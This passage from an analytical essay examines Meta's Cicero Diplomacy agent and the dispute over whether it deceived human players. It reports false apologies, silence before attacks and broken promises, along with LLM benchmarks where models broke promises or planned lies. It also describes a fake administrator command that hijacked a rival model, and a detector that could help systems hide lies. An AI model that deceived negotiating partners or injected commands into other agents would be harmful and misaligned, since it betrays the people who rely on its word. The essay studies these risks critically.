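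This example supports Park and colleagues' argument more strongly than any in their own paper. Cicero recomputed its plan after each message it received, so the apology was false unless the message really had arrived too late. The apology recurred, and it preserved trust that Cicero would otherwise have lost. Wongkamjan and colleagues give a very similar example from human play, in which a player breaks a commitment and covers it up by falsely claiming to have mistyped the order.

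Zijlstra's account also supports part of Meta's defense. In it, Cicero mostly avoids false statements about its current moves, and there is no sign that it planned its excuses in advance. It is misleading to say, as Dharna and colleagues do, that Cicero "learned to exploit" features of the negotiation phase. Meta's team wrote the value filter and set its thresholds, and it trained the dialogue model to imitate people, not to find messages that win games. The silence followed from that design, and the apology probably came from imitating human players.

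Zijlstra was recalling games from almost four years earlier and gave no counts. Still, an expert who worked on Cicero had little reason to invent a habit that reflects badly on it.

### Meta's reply and the rules of the game

The journal *Patterns* published the paper by Park and colleagues on 10 May 2024. The central charge did not soften in peer review. The phrases "expert liar" and "premeditated deception" both appear in the 2023 preprint, and Live Science quotes both in *'Master of deception'*, its report on the journal version.

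Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions when Agence France-Presse asked for comment, according to the agency's story in the Taipei Times (2024). The company called Cicero "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. In the quoted reply, Meta neither conceded the claim nor defended Cicero's honesty, and it did not repeat the team's earlier explanation that Cicero had changed its plans.

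Michael Rovatsos, an AI professor at the University of Edinburgh, offered a different defense in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024). He pointed out that backstabbing is as normal in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker, and argued that what matters is that players know they can be bluffed, including by an AI opponent. The people in Meta's league knew that other players might lie to them, but not that one of those players was a program.

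The objection would be decisive against a charge of cheating, but Park and colleagues complain that Meta claimed more honesty for Cicero than it delivered. Without that claim, there would have been little reason to expect honesty from a Diplomacy program. In a statement quoted by Live Science, Park said Meta "failed to train its AI to win honestly."

Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, directed the criticism at Meta. Chávez Heras told Science Media Centre Spain that a system trained to win at Diplomacy will naturally use deceit, and that the people who give it that goal are part of the system. Chávez Heras then asked whether Cicero was more deceptive than the company that had tried to persuade the public that the program wouldn't lie to win. This criticism is fair for some of Meta's publicity but too harsh on the researchers, who disclosed both the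 value filter and the contradictory messages in their *Science* paper and released the transcripts that their critics used.

### What is still in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether deception requires intention. Rovatsos holds that AI systems have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive, and that words such as "betrayal" only confuse matters. Wongkamjan and colleagues, by contrast, count it as deception when a player promises a move, changes plans and doesn't tell the partner, even if the player meant no harm, because the partner may act on the false belief. By that standard, the Cicero team's own explanation of Cicero's broken promises describes deception.

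Whether France lied or changed its plan makes little difference to England, which leaves the same territory undefended either way. The distinction matters more to anyone trying to fix the program, because a better intent check would stop Cicero from making promises that contradict its plan but would not stop it from changing the plan afterward. To address those changes, Cicero would have to tell its partner about them or give its promises more weight when choosing moves.

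Silence is harder to classify. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top Diplomacy players deliberately deceive others without saying anything untrue, so a program that never stated a falsehood could still deceive. But no Diplomacy player expects an enemy to announce an attack, and an experienced player may take sudden silence as a warning. Park and colleagues' definition also requires causing a false belief, and failing to correct one is not quite the same. The silence looks much worse when a false apology follows, because the apology gives the player a wrong explanation for what happened.

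It is also unclear how much a few transcripts can prove. Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" but describe only four, two of them from a single game that Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They say deception helped Cicero win, although its tactics may well have been enough. They were looking for deception and did not report how often Cicero kept its word. Other cases of deception could be missing from the released data, because a plot like the one against England is visible only if both of the other players agreed to publication.

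The apologies would be a good place to start a proper count because their wording is easy to search for. If the released records include the time of each message, researchers could check how often Cicero had already received the message it claimed to have missed.

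## What the episode implies for agents that negotiate in the real world

Meta's researchers hoped their work on Cicero would help people and AI systems work together. In the ethics section of their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues write that an agent could steer a conversation to teach someone a new skill or to defraud them of money. The same mechanism would serve both purposes. In Diplomacy, the intent behind a message can contain only moves on a board, but in another program it could contain a bank transfer. The team also recognized that making a program follow its operator's intentions doesn't protect people if the operator means harm. They called for more research before anyone used such systems outside the game.

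### What carries over from the game

As in real bargaining, Diplomacy players talk in private, may break their promises, and need people whose interests partly conflict with their own. Bakhtin and colleagues cite other researchers who observed that real relationships "almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests." A buyer and a supplier, for example, both want a deal but disagree about the price.

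In other ways the game is harsher than most commerce. No court enforces a promise between France and England, while a supplier can sue over a broken contract. The league's players could not easily recognize each other from one game to the next, while companies often deal with the same partners for years. The seven scores always add up to 1, so one player's gain is always a loss for others, but a trade can leave both sides better off. An agent that breaks promises in Diplomacy might keep them where breaking them costs money.

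Real bargaining is riskier than Diplomacy in some ways. Real deals have open-ended terms, such as delivery dates, warranties, and who pays if something breaks, which leave more room to mislead people without saying anything false. A company's agent could also talk to thousands of customers who never meet, so none of them would notice that it mistreats them all in the same way.

It is more doubtful whether Cicero's success would transfer to real negotiations. Its planner could compare moves because the rules of Diplomacy define every legal move and a value model had learned to evaluate positions. Its dialogue model learned from tens of thousands of human games. A freight negotiation has no fixed set of moves, since either side can propose a clause that nobody has used before. Comparable training data is also scarce, because companies rarely publish their private negotiations together with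 what each side did afterward.

Cicero's honesty depended on an intent check, which needs a planned move in a form that a program can evaluate. A developer who took Cicero's dialogue model out of Diplomacy would lose the planner and therefore the check.

### General language models without a planner

General-purpose language models do not need an archive of games, because they can already converse about almost anything. The online publication Every ran Diplomacy games among a dozen of them to see whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word while competing.

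In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues turned such games into a test any language model can take. Their software describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and collects the model's messages and orders. The model gets no Diplomacy training and no separate planner. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest, and the smallest models scored lowest. No people took part, so the scores do not show how these models compare with Cicero.

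Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises for four of the models, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises France made and sorted them by type. If it found several candidates, they counted only the one it was most confident about. Another copy then checked France's next orders. Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The table gives the share broken for each type.

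| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (not interfering) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defense (non-aggression pacts) | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offense (joint attacks) | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support (helping another unit) | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern shows an emerging sense of strategic trade-offs, with the models keeping promises that require little sacrifice and breaking those that would limit their options. Incompetence could also explain much of it. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. With the basic prompts, 59% of Mistral-Small's orders told a unit to stay where it was. A promise of support requires one exact order, and the models often got support orders wrong. Across the benchmark,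 the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid.

The overall rates also depend on what a model tends to promise. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises concerned joint attacks, and all four models broke most promises of that type. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 but still kept each type at its own actual rate, its overall rate would have been about 40%, and the gap between the two models would have been roughly a third smaller.

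Comparing these figures directly with Cicero's would exaggerate how reliable it was. Cicero broke commitments in only 0.76% of its messages to people, but that is a share of all messages, most of which may have contained no promise, while Duffy and colleagues count only promises. If one in twenty of Cicero's messages had contained a promise, it would have broken about 15% of them. If one in fifty had, it would have broken 38%. The GPT-4o judge also counted indirect violations, which the parser used on Cicero's games would miss. On a sample of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings gave the same answer 84% of the time, but copies of one model can share the same mistakes.

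Duffy's figures show that nothing in these models ties their messages to their actions. Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned to give. A general model writes a promise in one step and its orders in another, and it may forget the promise, decide to break it or misjudge the board.

The operator's instructions also matter a lot. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to demand aggression, telling the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards," Devstral-Small went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten.

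### Persuasion, style and planned lies

Duffy and colleagues ran a separate experiment on persuasion. They set up a late-game position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which fits Cicero's success in winning players back with false apologies.

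The most effective method bypassed negotiation by putting a fake administrator's command in Turkey's message, ordering the recipient to obey. This succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies, and improved relations by more than twice as much as the best honest or dishonest argument. Mistral-Small is a small model and had no instructions to resist such tricks, so stronger agents may do better. Still, an agent that bargains with strangers has to read text the other side wrote, and a sentence in an offer could take control of it, a risk human negotiators don't face.

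General models also negotiate in a different style from people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) looked for eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring. Lying is not one of the eight. Players who used these tactics tended to gain more territory that game year, but the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.24) and do not show that the tactics caused the gains.

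The researchers then had three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters write replies in 1,000 situations from human games. All three fell short of people in offering reassurance and personal thoughts. Training them further on 18,420 human messages narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more.

Another team selected training messages from turns in which the sender's territory grew, so a lie that worked could get into the data as easily as an honest offer. That is a drawback for anyone building an honest negotiator. Cicero's team had at least tried to remove dishonest turns before training the model that inferred players' intentions.

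Newer models can plan deception well when a game requires it. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to survive while the other players try to identify its leader. Each team consisted of copies of one model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the best player, with an expected win rate of about 92% against Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

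In one game, an evil player controlled by Astra privately suggested that its team's leader accuse it. The leader did so, the good players executed that player, and another player confirmed that it had been evil. The leader became the most trusted player at the table, and the evil team won. The players wrote the scheme down before carrying it out, so a change of plan cannot explain the deception. But the rules required the evil team to deceive, so the game measures how well a model can lie, not whether it would lie for a customer who had asked only for a good price.

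To study that, researchers need games in which lying is optional and a record of what each model planned. Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment in *When Agents Lie*. Three frontier models played six games, each over ten rounds. In every round a model stated its intention in private, then announced a move to the group, then acted. If the private intention already contradicted the announcement, the model had planned to break its word. No such record has settled the dispute about Cicero's promise to England over the North Sea. But the method has a weakness that Cicero's design did not, because a language model's private statement is more text that the model may not act on, whereas Cicero's intent contained the orders it would play if nothing changed.

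### Building a more honest negotiator

Cicero was honest only about its next move, but most of what matters in a business relationship comes later. Suppose a buyer's agent truthfully tells a supplier that it plans to order 500 units this month. The supplier hires staff, expecting more orders. Next month the agent recalculates and buys from someone else. It never said anything false, but it let the supplier rely on orders it had not planned to place.

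A developer could forbid an agent to talk about later dealings unless its planner has considered them, and could make it tell the other side when a plan changes. Cicero had neither rule. Following these rules would do little to improve an agent's score on current tests. Duffy's promise tracker and the count of Cicero's broken commitments cover only the current turn, so an agent could do well on both and still abandon every partner a year later.

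Silence is a harder problem. A filter that picks messages by their expected result will tend to block the truth whenever it would hurt the agent's position, as Cicero's value filter did before an attack. But a seller who keeps quiet about the lowest acceptable price isn't deceiving anyone, and no company would use an agent that had to reveal it. It would make more sense to let an agent decline to answer but not invent a reason for its silence. The operator could also log blocked messages. An auditor, unlike the customer, could then see whether the filter kept blocking honest answers shortly before the agent broke off a deal.

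The most direct remedy for broken promises is to make them expensive. Cicero's rule for choosing orders could include a penalty:

$$a_i^{*} = \arg\max_{a_i}\big[\,u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda\ln\tau_i(a_i) - c\,b(a_i)\,\big]$$

Here $b(a_i)$ is the number of promises the orders would break, and $c$ is the penalty for breaking one. In the earlier example, where a person would keep a promise 90% of the time, Cicero would break it for a gain of about 0.007. With $c = 0.05$, the gain would have to exceed 0.057, about 40% of an average player's score.

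A fixed penalty would create its own problems. Opponents could extract a promise from the agent and then attack, so the promise would have to lapse if the other side broke its word. The agent might also learn to make fewer and vaguer promises.

Loyalty may also lower an agent's score. When Duffy and colleagues banned talking, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but when they allowed it, the difference was 0.65, which could easily have been chance. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

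Parties to a real negotiation can use binding contracts or deposits, which the rules of Diplomacy exclude. These make a broken promise costly whatever the agent's planner computes, and the other side does not need to understand the software. They work only if the company behind the agent has to honor what the agent promises. For ordinary purchases, enforceable promises would probably do more good than any change to Cicero's formula.

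### Spotting offers that are too good to be true

Cicero's own value model can help to catch liars. The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025 uses it to compute three quantities for each proposal. Let $R$ be the recipient's expected score and $P$ the proposer's. Both depend on whether the recipient accepts or ignores the request, and on whether the proposer keeps or breaks the promise made in return:

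$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= R(\text{accept},\text{keep}) - R(\text{ignore},\text{keep})\\
\text{switch} &= R(\text{accept},\text{keep}) - R(\text{accept},\text{break})\\
\text{edge} &= P(\text{accept},\text{break}) - P(\text{ignore},\text{break})
\end{aligned}$$

The names come from scams: the bait draws the victim in, the switch does the damage, and the edge is the swindler's profit. Say Austria asks Italy for help. Italy's expected score is 0.20 if both do as agreed, 0.15 if Italy ignores the request while Austria keeps its side, and 0.08 if Italy helps and Austria attacks. The bait is 0.05 and the switch 0.12. If Italy's help also makes Austria's attack more profitable, Italy has good reason to be suspicious. (The numbers are invented.)

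In the test on 1,000 messages, this detector raised only one false alarm but missed most of the lies. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a general model, caught 55% of the lies when asked directly whether each message was deceptive. But it flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

The new detector flagged 1.4% of the messages tested from Meta's much larger collection of games, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of those flags. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so they would also have counted an honest change of plan as deception.

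Wongkamjan and colleagues want the detector to make people pause before accepting a suspicious offer, and they write that catching as many lies as possible matters most for this. It still misses too many lies to meet that standard, and a user might take the absence of a warning as a sign that an offer is safe. The researchers have not tried it with people in live games.

The detector's one false alarm in the first test came when Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three quantities measure how tempting a betrayal would be, not whether anyone plans one. A negotiator can still use them to see where to ask for a guarantee.

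Using the method on a house sale or a supply contract would require a value model for that kind of deal. The model would have to include what each outcome is worth to the other side, which people usually keep secret. Wongkamjan and colleagues warn that work on detecting deception could help future systems hide it. For example, an agent with the detector's value model could choose the lies the detector is least likely to flag.

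### Risk rules and disclosure

Park and colleagues want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk by default, which would impose requirements such as risk assessment and human oversight. They also call for more funding for research on detecting and reducing AI deception, and for "bot-or-not" laws that would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

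The high-risk label seems excessive for Cicero itself. Cicero could only move armies on a map and send messages about them, and a player it deceived lost a game. A rule based on the ability to deceive would also cover a poker program. Entering Cicero in league games without telling the other players it was an AI was more serious, but the researchers made that decision, and rules for experiments on people could deal with it.

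The argument is weaker for general models, because a model that plays Diplomacy can also answer a tenant's emails about the rent. Yet almost any capable language model can deceive, so a rule based on that ability would not help regulators decide where to look first. It would be more practical to apply strict requirements when an agent bargains with people over money, housing or work, and to make its operator keep the records an investigator would need. For Cicero, those records would have been its intents and its blocked messages.

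Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. A bot that posed as a human salesperson while haggling over a car could break that law, but Cicero's league games involved neither a sale nor a vote. The European Union's AI Act more broadly requires that systems that interact with people be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. That requirement protects people, so it does not help when one company's agent deceives another's.

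Disclosure would have corrected the false belief that all the league's players were human, but it would not have stopped Cicero from going silent before an attack or making excuses afterward. Disclosure can also change how people treat the agent. In the later games, where players knew that a program was taking part, they lied to Cicero more often than to each other. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to hide that its agent is a program, even if the agent never lies about anything else, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.
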